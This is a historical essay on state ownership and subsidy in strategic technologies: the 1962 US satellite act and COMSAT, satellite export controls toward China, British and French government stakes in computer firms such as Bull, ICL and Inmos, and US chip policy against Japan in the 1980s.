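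Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma, who chaired the Senate's space committee, introduced his own bill while Kennedy was still considering Welsh's. Under Kerr's plan the carriers would own the corporation, and those with the most business would hold the most stock. Welsh remembered the price as a million dollars a share. Some passages matched Welsh's unpublished draft word for word, and he was certain somebody had shown Kerr the draft.

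Kennedy rejected carrier-only ownership in his letter to Congress of February 1962. He called the system "a government-created monopoly" and said the government could not in good conscience reserve a federally developed enterprise for a few existing companies. Regulators let a telephone company earn a return on its approved investments, known as its rate base. Kennedy did accept the carriers' argument that counting satellite investment in that base would let them spread the early losses over all their international services and keep satellite charges down.

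Kennedy's bill therefore created two classes of stock. Anyone could buy Class A shares, which carried votes and dividends. Only carriers could buy Class B shares, which carried neither but counted towards the rate base. The table compares the bill, as printed in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Communications Satellites* (1962), with the law Congress passed six months later.

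| | Kennedy's bill, February 1962 | The Act, August 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Open to anyone | Half reserved for carriers that the FCC approved, half for everyone else |
| Largest holding | 15 per cent of the voting shares authorised and 25 per cent of those issued | 10 per cent for an owner that was not a carrier; 50 per cent for all carriers together |
| First share price | At least $1,000 | At most $100 |
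| Board | Nine to thirteen directors, all elected by shareholders | Fifteen: six elected by carriers, six by other shareholders, three appointed by the president |
| Votes for directors | No shareholder could vote for more than two | No carrier could vote for more than three |
| White House oversight | Officials chosen by the president could read the company's files and attend its board meetings | No such officials |

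Congress moved towards Kerr on ownership by giving the carriers half of the voting stock, but away from him on price. Welsh had set a high minimum price to keep people of modest means out of a speculative investment, while Congress wanted as many Americans as possible to own shares. Kerr had objected loudly to the White House officials, but then insisted that the president appoint three directors. Welsh testified against this because it made it unclear whether the company was private.

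The Act stated that the corporation was not a government agency, but gave the government several powers over it. The FCC regulated its rates and had to ensure competition in equipment purchasing. The FCC could also require the corporation to serve a particular country if the secretary of state judged that service to be in the national interest. NASA would launch the satellites for a fee. The president supervised the corporation's dealings with foreign governments, and Congress kept the right to amend or repeal the charter.

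### The case for public ownership

The main opponents were Senators Wayne Morse of Oregon and Estes Kefauver of Tennessee. Kefauver chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee and in 1956 had attacked the administration's reliance on private reactors. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*, their allies included Representative Emanuel Celler, a telecommunications workers' union, and the communications scholars Dallas Smythe and Herbert Schiller. Some of them proposed a substitute bill to create a public satellite authority. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Communications satellite legislation* (1962) lists that bill among the proposals at the committee's April hearings.

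Their first objection was that the public had already paid for the technology. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985), Fensterwald, the staff director of Kefauver's subcommittee, said the government had spent several billion dollars and he saw no reason to hand the results to private industry. Kefauver had also said that the gains would go to shareholders and the few Americans who made international calls.

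The opponents also denied that satellites were a natural monopoly, a business in which one supplier is cheaper than several. Fensterwald said that nobody would lay two railways side by side, but that satellites needed only rules on orbits and radio frequencies. Kefauver wanted the government to keep the system or, failing that, to open the research to every company that wanted to compete. The bill did neither. Morse worried less about whether private owners could run satellites than about whether they would run them in the public interest.

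AT&T was the particular danger because it had more assets than all the other international carriers together and owned cables that a good satellite system would threaten. The Harvard Crimson's 1963 editorial *Really Free Enterprise* also raised a diplomatic objection. In other large countries the state owned the communications monopoly, so foreign governments would have to negotiate with an American company while the State Department only advised.

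The opponents also did not accept that the Soviet challenge required a private monopoly or great haste. Fensterwald thought the work could have continued as a government programme, as other NASA programmes had. When his interviewer brought up Sputnik and Soviet advances, he replied that the Soviets "did not have a private company". He said most opponents would have welcomed a worldwide system under the United Nations.

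The claim about public money was only partly right. AT&T designed and paid for Telstar, the satellite that relayed live television across the Atlantic in July 1962, and reimbursed NASA for the launch. Whalen concludes in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965* that AT&T and Hughes Aircraft developed most of the technology privately and that the government stepped in largely to show that the United States was in the space race. But Telstar reached orbit on a publicly developed rocket, and in 1961 NASA gave Hughes a contract worth about $4 million for three experimental satellites.

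### The filibuster

The House passed the bill on May 3, 1962, by 354 votes to 9. The Senate began debating it in mid-June, and the opponents started a filibuster, talking at length to prevent a vote. They included Morse, who had set the record for the longest one-person filibuster in 1953. *Turning Point*, a Senate history page, counts ten liberal Democrats in the group, while Fensterwald remembered 22 or 23 senators taking turns. Most of them had long condemned the filibuster because Southern senators used it against civil rights bills. Russell Long of Louisiana, who Fensterwald said was the only Southerner among them with real experience of the tactic, taught the others how to hold the floor.

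Fensterwald believed the group came very close to winning. Several routine laws, on matters such as farm loans and Treasury borrowing, had to be renewed by June 30, and he expected the administration to drop the satellite bill if the debate continued past that date. Albert Gore of Tennessee, who had sponsored the government reactors in 1956, persuaded the group to give way long enough to pass the renewals. Fensterwald blamed the later defeat on this pause, not on the merits of the bill. The timing does not fit his account well, since the decisive vote came more than six weeks after the deadline. At most, the group gave up its best bargaining position in June.

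On August 13 the Senate voted 56 to 19 against a Gore amendment that would have put the State Department in charge of all negotiations with other countries, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Move On Satellite*. The next day senators voted 63 to 27 for cloture, which ends debate and required a two-thirds majority. Only four cloture motions had succeeded before, the last in 1927. Western senators who normally opposed cloture on principle helped pass this one.

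The Senate passed the bill on August 17 by 66 votes to 11, and Kennedy signed it two weeks later. In *Remarks Upon Signing the Communications Satellite Act* (Kennedy, 1962), he promised that no single company would have the power to dominate the corporation.

According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, AT&T bought 29 per cent of the shares. This made it by far the most important owner, but the Crimson's claim of a controlling interest was wrong. Fensterwald still maintained in 1985 that AT&T had dominated the company and that the two-class arrangement in Kennedy's bill had been cosmetic, but COMSAT's most important early decision suggests otherwise. It rejected a joint offer from AT&T and RCA for satellites in medium orbits and bought from Hughes instead. Because the Hughes satellite would stay above one point on the equator, ground stations could use simpler and cheaper antennas,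 which poorer countries wanted.

COMSAT raised $200 million and launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. Grosselin reports that it cost $7 million to develop and carried 240 voice circuits, when all the transatlantic cables together had 317.

### One global system under American leadership

American officials wanted COMSAT to run a single worldwide system, and foreign governments wanted a share in it. Documents in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* show that American aims in early 1964 included a system that would "reflect US political and technological leadership" and have no competitor. The United States was then the only country to have launched communications satellites, and its negotiators expected their bargaining power to be greatest in those first years.

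COMSAT preferred to deal with each country separately, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together, and some objected to sharing satellites with the American military. The State Department hesitated to press the company because Congress had wanted the department involved as little as possible. Gore's amendment would have removed much the same difficulty. In August 1964 the parties agreed to create Intelsat, an international organisation in which COMSAT held more than half the votes.

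The United States also invited the Soviet Union to talks several times in 1963, with no result. Moscow accepted in February 1964, but American officials did not want the Soviets to delay the global system they had publicly proposed. The State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, recommended waiting until June. By then, he wrote, talks with the Europeans would be far enough along to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal".

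Kefauver's second choice, competition, eventually arrived. In 1965 the television network ABC proposed a satellite system of its own, and in 1974 Western Union launched the first American satellite for domestic communications. A private rival to Intelsat entered the international market in 1986. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) recommended changes to the 1962 Act to promote competition and privatisation.

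### Selling satellites to China

By the early 1990s communications satellites were a large international business. Whalen estimated that 10 to 20 were launched each year, at about $75 million apiece. China was selling launches on its Long March rockets. American satellite makers wanted to use them because they were cheap and the space shuttle had stopped carrying commercial satellites after the Challenger disaster of 1986.

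Sending a satellite abroad for launch is legally an export. For years the State Department licensed most such exports under the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and military equipment. President Reagan approved the first launches of US satellites from China in 1988. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned satellite exports to China unless the president issued a waiver. Bush and Clinton both issued waivers repeatedly.

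Satellite companies, led by Hughes, asked Clinton to move export licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which gives more weight to trade. They argued that State's licensing was slow and unpredictable and would lose them orders to European manufacturers. The secretary of state, Warren Christopher, decided against the change in October 1995, siding with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Clinton overruled him in March 1996, and the transfer took effect that autumn.

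Two rocket failures undid the policy. In January 1995 a Long March rocket failed while carrying a satellite built by Hughes. In February 1996 another, carrying a Space Systems/Loral satellite, crashed near its launch site in Sichuan and killed at least six people, by the official Chinese count. Insurers wanted to know the causes, and engineers from the two companies helped to investigate. Loral's review panel sent its findings to the Chinese in May 1996 without a State Department licence. Hughes had approval from the Commerce Department for its own discussions with the Chinese, but not from the State Department. Critics feared that the advice would also improve Chinese ballistic missiles, since space rockets and long-range missiles share much of their technology.

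The affair became public in 1998 and soon turned into a partisan scandal. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party, and Clinton had approved another Loral launch in China while the Justice Department was investigating the company. In October 1998 Congress passed a law returning commercial satellites and their parts to the Munitions List from March 15, 1999. The executive branch normally decides what belongs on that list, but now no president could remove satellites from it without a new law.

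A House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published its findings in May 1999, after the change had taken effect. It concluded that both companies had given China information that made its rockets more reliable and could help its missile programme. The companies denied harming national security. Loral settled with the government for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million the next year.

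### What the controls cost

The 1999 rules covered sales to allies as well as to China. They also covered parts, so a European satellite with one controlled American component needed American permission before it could go to a Chinese launch site. The French-led manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space responded by advertising satellites free of such components. A Long March rocket put one of them, Chinasat 6B, into orbit in 2007.

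The best-known figures on the effect of the rules come from the trade publication The Space Review. The Economist repeated them in 2008, reporting that American firms' share of the commercial satellite market had averaged 83 per cent before 1999 and had since fallen to 50 per cent. American firms did lose share, but how much of the loss the controls caused is disputed. Customers ordered only a few dozen large satellites a year, so a few contracts could change the percentage substantially. European manufacturers were merging and improving in the same period, the euro was weak when the rules changed, and demand collapsed with the telecommunications bust of 2001.

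A Commerce Department survey suggested a smaller loss. Space companies attributed between about $1 billion and $2 billion in lost sales from 2009 to 2012 to the controls. These were the companies' own estimates, and most of the companies wanted looser rules. The controls probably cost American manufacturers some orders and encouraged foreign competitors, but the drop from 83 to 50 per cent does not measure their effect.

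Both sides of the dispute cited China. Supporters of the controls said that selling satellites to China, or launching them there, helped a rival improve its missiles. Opponents replied that China could buy from Europe and was learning to build its own satellites, so the rules denied it little and mostly weakened the American companies that the Pentagon needed to stay ahead in space. Nvidia and its critics later had much the same argument over selling AI chips to China.

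The opponents made progress when the Pentagon adopted part of their argument. In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported to Congress that most communications satellites, and some less capable imaging satellites, could leave the Munitions List without harming national security. In January 2013 President Barack Obama signed a law that gave the executive branch back the power to decide. The administration published new rules in May 2014, and most satellites and parts returned to Commerce Department licensing that November.

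Throughout, Congress kept the ban on exporting satellites to China and launching them there. The 2014 rules made it easier to sell satellites to nearly every other country, including the allies whose manufacturers had profited from the earlier restrictions.

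## Computers in Britain and France, 1964 to 1984

The British and French governments saw the United States as their rival in computers, whereas American politicians had named the Soviet Union as the rival in reactors and satellites. The United States was an ally, and its companies already supplied much of the British and French markets. Both governments believed they were falling behind and took shares in computer companies. The American government had instead built up IBM and its competitors by buying from them.

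### The loss of Bull and the American embargo

France's leading computer maker, Compagnie des Machines Bull, ran short of money in the early 1960s while trying to keep up with IBM. Early in 1964 General Electric offered to buy a stake. The government refused and looked for French investors, but they could not supply enough money or technology, and General Electric took control later that year.

In the same months the United States restricted sales to the French nuclear programme. President de Gaulle was building a nuclear force outside NATO's command, and in April 1964 the White House, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), told officials to prevent any assistance, including equipment sales, that would significantly affect the force's timing, quality or cost. The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted large computers from IBM and a smaller American firm, Control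 Data. Late that year Secretary of State Rusk was still undecided about blocking two computer sales. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, he weighed their effect on the French weapons programme and on America's reputation as a supplier, and did not mention the French computer industry. Mounier-Kuhn (2013), in *Les supercalculateurs*, dates the American refusal to May 1965.

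De Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a national computing programme, in July 1966. *Will US Export Restrictions Work?*, an essay from the Indian economic research institute NCAER, presents the American refusal and the loss of Bull as part of the background to the plan. It says the government envisaged spending more than a billion francs.

The embargo probably did more to win political support for the plan than to shape it. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed that the civilian side of the CEA could buy large American computers but the weapons division could not. The civilian side received a Control Data 6600 a year later and one of IBM's largest machines in 1968. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the plan focused on medium-sized business computers, and its proposal for a large one remained very vague. By 1969 France had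 148 large computers, more than any other country except the United States.

The ban on computers for weapons design lasted longer. In 1975 Control Data applied to sell the French weapons division a newer model, the 7600. IBM objected because officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden, according to *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, which Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. In a memo to President Ford, Kissinger wrote that the French attached "very great practical and symbolic significance" to the computer.

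The best-known French statement of the race argument appeared after the plan had begun. In *Le Défi américain* ("The American Challenge", 1967), the journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber warned that American companies were taking over Europe's most advanced industries from inside Europe. He attributed their success to management, education and scale, and wanted European countries to pool their efforts and spend more on education. He did not want to keep American investment out, and he did not propose a protected national computer company as the remedy.

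### CII and its customers

The plan centred on the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), formed at the end of 1966 from small French computer firms that belonged to private electrical groups. The government funded CII and pressed public bodies to buy its machines. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, finds that officials ended up with the "arsenal" system they had wanted to avoid, in which the state pays for a product, organises the work and is also the customer.

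The French state was unreliable even as a customer. Mounier-Kuhn found in *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions* that IBM remained strong in private business and in large parts of the government-controlled sector, and sometimes increased its dominance. National security had helped to justify a French computer industry, but air defence officers also cited it as a reason to keep their IBM computers. They argued that a change would be a security risk. Civilian air traffic controllers could not make that argument and had to switch to CII's incompatible machines.

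In 1975 the French government approved CII's merger with Honeywell Bull, the old Bull company, which Honeywell had acquired when it bought General Electric's computer business in 1970. French shareholders held 53 per cent of the merged company and Honeywell the rest, so Bull was back under French majority ownership, but the plan to build an independent French technology had failed. Time, which described CII as 24 per cent government-controlled, reported that France was giving up the "chimera" of a home-grown rival to IBM, which was a little harsh given the French majority.

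### The nationalisation of Bull

François Mitterrand, a Socialist, won the presidency in 1981, and a law of February 1982 nationalised five industrial groups, 39 banks and two financial companies. One of the groups, Saint-Gobain, was the main French shareholder in Bull. The government then negotiated with Honeywell, which cut its holding from 47 per cent to about 20.

The Socialists and Communists had listed Honeywell Bull among the companies to nationalise in their Common Programme of 1972. They wanted public ownership so that the state could direct investment and take economic power away from private owners. Fear of American computers does not explain the nationalisation programme, which also covered banks, chemicals and aluminium. De Gaulle and his two successors had all worried about dependence on American computers, but they had used only subsidies, preferential orders and a minority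 stake. The race argument had more influence on what the Socialists did with Bull after nationalising it, when they made it part of a programme to catch up with American and Japanese electronics.

Bull lost heavily under public ownership, and in 1993 and 1994 the state put in about 11 billion francs of new capital. It sold most of its shares later in the decade, and the French technology company Atos bought Bull in 2014. On March 31, 2026 the French state became Bull's sole shareholder again, in a deal that Atos Group (2026) valued at up to €404 million. According to AFP's *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026), the business builds machines for artificial intelligence and for developing nuclear weapons. The United States had refused to sell France computers for nuclear weapons development sixty years earlier. In the same AFP report, the economy minister, Roland Lescure, called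 the purchase "a decisive step for France's technological sovereignty".

### ICL

Britain still had substantial computer makers of its own in the 1960s. In June 1968 Tony Benn, the Labour government's minister of technology, asked the House of Commons to approve a merger of the two largest, International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) and English Electric Computers, to form International Computers Limited (ICL). Benn said that Britain could not "afford to depend wholly on foreign or foreign-controlled manufacturers" (Hansard, 1968). He also worried about the balance of payments, because imports would otherwise supply much of a market that was growing by more than 25 per cent a year.

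Benn attributed the American lead to a very large home market and to defence and space spending, which let companies spread the cost of research over worldwide sales. He thought British aid was more cost-effective because it went directly to computers rather than arising as a by-product of other projects. But American military contracts had also given IBM a customer for finished machines. ICL received a research grant but still had to compete for most of its sales, although ministries favoured British computers where they could.

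The government offered up to £13.5 million for research over four years, on condition that the company raise its own research spending, and paid £3.5 million for 10.5 per cent of the shares. Plessey, a telecommunications manufacturer, and English Electric each held 18 per cent, according to the Science Museum Group's *International Computers Limited*, and ICT's former shareholders held the rest. Benn told the House, "It is not a nationalisation." The government could nominate a director but did not intend to take part in daily management.

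David Price, speaking for the Conservative opposition, also wanted a strong British computer industry, and he supported the grant. He objected to the shares, quoting The Times's argument that a tenth of the company gave the government neither control nor a profit worth having. Benn had defended the shares when he opened the debate. The government sometimes recovered its aid through a levy on sales of the product it had supported, but this grant covered the company's whole range, so he wanted a return that depended on the company's overall progress.

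More seriously, Price did not believe that Britain alone could support a company with ICL's wide range of machines. At the end of 1967 Britain had 1,400 computers installed, while the United States had about 35,000 of the 50,000 in the Western world. Although ICL had roughly half of current British orders, Price urged it to find a European partner. Benn had already told another MP that the government had considered international links first, but had concluded that leaving two small British firms to pursue different technologies would be a great mistake.

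The company's need for money supports Price's account. The government had planned to spend £17 million, but the annual payments listed in Hansard (1977) total £57 million by September 1976, most of it paid after the original grant had run out. In May 1976 the government transferred its shares to the National Enterprise Board, a public holding company that Labour had created the year before. According to Hansard (1976), the board bought a further 13.9 per cent for nearly £7 million from the General Electric Company, a British firm unrelated to the American one.

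Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government sold the state's entire holding in ICL in December 1979, at a profit. Little more than a year later ICL was close to collapse, and the same government guaranteed £200 million of its loans, although the state no longer owned shares in it. The company turned to Fujitsu of Japan for technology, and another British company, STC, bought it in 1984. Fujitsu acquired control in 1990 and, according to Abram's *ICL a British flagship*, absorbed the brand in 2002.

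### Inmos

The National Enterprise Board went further in semiconductors, where it founded a company, Inmos. Peter Shore, a Labour minister at the time, later explained in a debate recorded in Hansard that the board acted because no private British firm was making microchips for the mass market in 1978, while America and Japan were "roaring ahead". One British and two American engineers started Inmos with £25 million of public money and the promise of another £25 million. They began in Colorado Springs, near the American industry's customers and skilled staff, and then built a research centre in Bristol and a factory at Newport in Wales.

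By the summer of 1984 the state had invested £65 million in Inmos and guaranteed some of its debts. Shore said that Inmos had 70 per cent of the world market for one type of fast memory chip, most of it in the United States. This was a small market. That summer a Conservative MP, Ian Lloyd, pointed out that Britain's largest chip company ranked only thirtieth in the world. Inmos was about to release the transputer, a processor that engineers could link in large numbers to build more powerful computers. The company had lost £13.8 million in 1983, according to Hansard (1984), but had become profitable in the last quarter.

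By then the Conservatives wanted to sell Inmos. AT&T proposed to take its factories in Newport and Colorado, while ICL would take the Bristol research centre. Shore told the Commons in June 1984 that handing Inmos to the Americans, and indirectly to the Japanese through ICL's partnership with Fujitsu, would be "little short of technological treason". He warned that Britain would become dependent on American law and presidential policy, as the CEA had found when it tried to buy computers. He also quoted John Ashworth, chairman of an official committee on information technology, who had written that in this race "there are stronger runners than ourselves and we are falling behind".

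Norman Tebbit, the trade and industry secretary, agreed that Britain needed a strong position in the industry. He told MPs that his department's support for research and product development had grown from about £50 million in 1978-79 to more than £200 million in 1983-84. The Conservatives were willing to subsidise private companies so that Britain could compete, but did not want the state to own one.

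In July Tebbit announced that Thorn EMI, a British electronics and music company, would buy the state's 76 per cent of Inmos for £95 million (Hansard, 1984). A later answer in Hansard (1992) put the profit at £29.6 million, a figure not adjusted for the high inflation of those years. Shore asked why the government had not kept a golden share, a special share that lets a government block a takeover. Tebbit said that the state could not keep controlling a company it had sold to another company, and that Inmos's success was the best protection against a foreign sale.

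That protection lasted five years. In 1989 Thorn EMI sold Inmos to SGS-Thomson for a 10 per cent stake in the buyer, a deal Tech Monitor called a "near giveaway". An Italian state holding company owned half of SGS-Thomson, and Thomson-CSF, whose parent the French government had nationalised in 1982, owned the other half. The British government had objected to public ownership of a chip maker and sold Inmos to a private company, but Inmos now belonged to a firm controlled by two foreign states.

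### Ownership in a country that is behind

Britain, France and the United States used much the same computers in these decades, and IBM was a major supplier in all three. The technology therefore cannot explain why the British and French governments bought shares in computer companies and the American government did not. The countries also differed in their political institutions and starting positions, and this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Britain and France had both nationalised coal, electricity and railways, so public ownership was a familiar remedy. They also had small home markets and firms that could not pay for the next generation of computers by themselves. Without a company like IBM, the American government might have bought shares too.

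Changes of government within each country provide a closer test, because the rivals and the technology stayed nearly the same. Labour founded Inmos and the Conservatives sold it six years later, although both parties thought Britain was falling behind. In France, conservative governments subsidised CII and the Socialists nationalised Bull. Circumstances still changed a little. Inmos had no buyers when it was only a plan, but by 1984 it had products, a modern factory and a need for new investment that the Treasury did not want to provide.

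## Chips and computers against Japan, 1981 to 1996

In the early 1980s, American officials and companies began to describe Japan as their rival in chips and computers. Japan was an ally that the United States was bound by treaty to defend, and the immediate danger was losing customers. Americans worried about Japanese electronics much as the British and French had worried about IBM. The US government responded with research money, looser antitrust rules and a trade agreement. It never bought a chip maker, and the director of a Pentagon agency lost his job soon after the agency invested in one small firm in 1990.

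### Memory chips and the Fifth Generation

Japanese companies gained most in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. According to Physics Today's *Japan and US sign truce in microchip war; victor in doubt*, they had 5 per cent of the world market for the standard type of DRAM in 1974 and 75 per cent by 1986. Their share of all chips grew from 20 per cent in 1975 to about 45 per cent. Fortune (1985) had put that share at 41 per cent a year earlier. Several American firms left the business. Intel stopped making DRAMs in 1985, and United Technologies closed its subsidiary Mostek, once the third-largest chip maker in the world.

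The Japanese government had helped by starting a joint research programme with the country's five largest chip makers in 1976. American companies also complained that Japanese manufacturers avoided American chips as a matter of government policy and dumped their own, selling them abroad below fair value. But price was only part of the Japanese lead. In 1986 a National Research Council panel judged that Japan was ahead in seven technologies critical to future chips, and the United States in three.

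The Fifth Generation project was a different kind of threat because it had not yet produced anything. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced it in 1981 as a ten-year effort to build computers for artificial intelligence. The machines would use logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan was about to take over a technology that Americans had invented. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable and suggested that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), called ARPA until 1972, could lead the American response.

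Many American computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as an alarmist, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history of the programme that DARPA set up soon afterwards. Congress took his warning seriously. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without a commercially successful machine.

### How a trade problem became a defence problem

Orders for American chips fell suddenly in December 1984, and the industry's lobbyists went to Washington. According to Glickman, in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, they presented the industry's shrinking market share as an urgent matter of national security. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, argued that the armed forces depended more than ever on the quality of electronic components.

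The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, made the fullest version of the argument in a February 1987 report. It reasoned that American forces relied on superior technology, which relied on electronics, which relied on chips. To stay at the front of chip making, a country had to produce in very large volumes, and only the commercial market bought that many chips. If American firms lost that market, they would also lose the technology, and the armed forces would have to buy it abroad. The board recommended a manufacturing institute that industry and the Pentagon would jointly support.

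In the 1950s military orders paid for computers that companies later adapted for civilian customers. By the 1980s civilians bought far more chips than the military did, so the Pentagon could no longer support the industry through its own purchases. Concern about weapons therefore became a reason to subsidise ordinary commercial manufacturing.

The last step in the argument, that buying from Japan would harm the armed forces, was the weakest. It held only if Japanese firms withheld chips or supplied them late. Some Americans suspected Japanese companies of refusing to export their newest components, which the companies denied. Japan relied on American protection, so it was unlikely to cut off supplies deliberately. It was more plausible that Japanese suppliers would serve Japanese customers first in a shortage, and in 1988 American computer makers complained that this was happening.

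### Research subsidies

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative began as a plan by Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, to advance chips, computer design and artificial intelligence together. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would want a visible return, so the plan also promised military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. DARPA proposed to spend about $1 billion over ten years, more than the computing office had spent in its first two decades.

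Roland and Shiman found that the Japanese threat was the argument that did most to win over Congress, even though Kahn and Cooper believed it least. Both men had visited Japan and returned convinced that the Japanese were far behind in computers and artificial intelligence and were taking the wrong approach. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and urged the agency to spend much more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the appropriation that December.

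In the terms of securitisation theory, the audience accepted a claim that the speakers themselves doubted. Yet Congress gave DARPA only an ordinary research budget. According to Glickman, nearly half of the research money went to industry. Much of the work on artificial intelligence fell short of the early promises, as the computer scientist Frederick Brooks had warned in a review of the plan. But in 1990 the Army used a planning program from the initiative to organise the movement of a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf, and DARPA's contracts helped Intel and the start-up Thinking Machines build some of the fastest computers of the time.

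Chip makers received their own subsidy in 1987. That August, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM, AT&T and Texas Instruments, incorporated a research consortium called SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". Congress allowed the Pentagon to contribute up to $100 million a year through DARPA, and the members matched its contributions. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could send engineers to SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, for six to thirty months. The consortium bought and tested manufacturing equipment and shared what it learned with members. It did not design chips, and its by-laws barred it from selling them.

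Only American-owned companies could join SEMATECH, which turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988, although members could still form joint ventures with foreign firms. Fees were highest relative to sales for companies with less than $100 million in chip sales, and smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford to join. Non-members also objected to a rule that made equipment makers wait a year before selling them machines developed with SEMATECH's help. SEMATECH suspended the rule in 1991.

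By then the consortium was changing its purpose. In 1991 it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had stopped developing better ways to make chips and was giving money to equipment companies instead.

Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, recalled in an interview for DARPA (2007) that SEMATECH had a "slow, confused start" before it did well. Congress renewed the original five-year commitment in 1993. In mid-1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on federal money by fiscal year 1997, which began in October 1996. Irwin and Klenow cite reports of an unwritten understanding in 1987 that the subsidy would end after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded.

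### Looser antitrust rules

American companies also wanted to do research together, as the Japanese chip makers had, but antitrust law let a company harmed by an illegal agreement among its competitors sue them for three times its losses. William Norris of the computer maker Control Data founded a consortium for joint research, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Planning began in 1981, and the member companies formed it in January 1983, with Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral, as its first president. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million. It was almost entirely private, and even in 1990 only about 11 per cent of its income came from the government, according to Physics Today.

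Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The Act required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition. It also limited damages to the actual loss, a third of the usual amount, if the companies had notified the government of the venture. Price-fixing remained illegal. *Technology Development in the 1990s* credits the law with removing the main antitrust uncertainties about joint research. Congress extended the law to joint manufacturing in 1993.

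The Japanese example clearly helped to produce the 1984 Act, but it does little to explain why the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM. The Justice Department had sued in January 1969, accusing the company of monopolising computers, and gave up in January 1982. William Baxter, who headed the antitrust division, said the case was without merit, whereas the Pentagon had defended AT&T before the 1956 decree by arguing that the military needed the company whole. When the department dropped the IBM case, Japan's Fifth Generation project had been public for only about three months. Even after that, IBM stayed out of MCC for fear of the Justice Department, as did Texas Instruments and Cray Research.

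### The 1986 chip agreement

Reagan's officials also turned to managed trade, in which governments negotiate prices or quantities instead of leaving them to the market. On July 31, 1986, minutes before an American deadline, Japan agreed to more than double its purchases of American chips, then worth $800 million a year, and to stop dumping in the United States and elsewhere. In return it avoided duties of 120 per cent on most of its memory chips. The Commerce Department would calculate a fair value for each Japanese producer's chips, and a company that sold for less would have to show that it was not dumping.

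The published agreement contained no target for sales in Japan. A Commerce official told reporters that the measure of Japanese cooperation would be "the bank balances of American chip manufacturers". But in a confidential side letter the Japanese government recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. The Americans treated this as a commitment, but the Japanese saw it as a hope. In April 1987 Reagan put tariffs of 100 per cent on about $300 million of Japanese goods, saying that Japan had not kept to the agreement. A second agreement in 1991 mentioned the 20 per cent figure openly, and foreign firms reached it in the last quarter of 1992.

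American computer makers paid part of the cost of protecting American chip makers. Japanese companies cut their DRAM production, and this, together with the American tariffs, caused prices to soar. By June 1988 a one-megabit chip cost $40, and some computer companies had to raise their own prices or make fewer machines. Glickman points out that the chip makers and the national security agencies had prevailed over the immediate interests of the computer industry. The race framing made this easier by treating American industry as one side, although some American companies sold memory chips and others had to buy them.

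### US Memories

The shortage led to a plan for an American memory company. An earlier attempt had ended in November 1988, when the organisers could not sign a large industrial partner. In June 1989 Sanford Kane, an IBM vice president, left to head US Memories, a venture backed by seven companies, including IBM, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment. IBM would license its technology. According to Physics Today's *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry*, the members would invest $500 million, borrow the same amount, build four factories and promise to buy a fixed share of their chips from the venture. Kane hoped to supply up to 40 per cent of the DRAMs that American computer makers needed by the mid-1990s.

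According to Time's *No Thanks, No Memories*, the plan failed within seven months, even though the government approved of it. The price of a one-megabit chip had already fallen to $14 by June 1989, and Kane could not sign any new investors, even after his team cut the plan by nearly two-thirds. Apple, Sun Microsystems and Unisys all declined. Joining would have tied a computer maker to one supplier, whose chips might not be the best or the cheapest.

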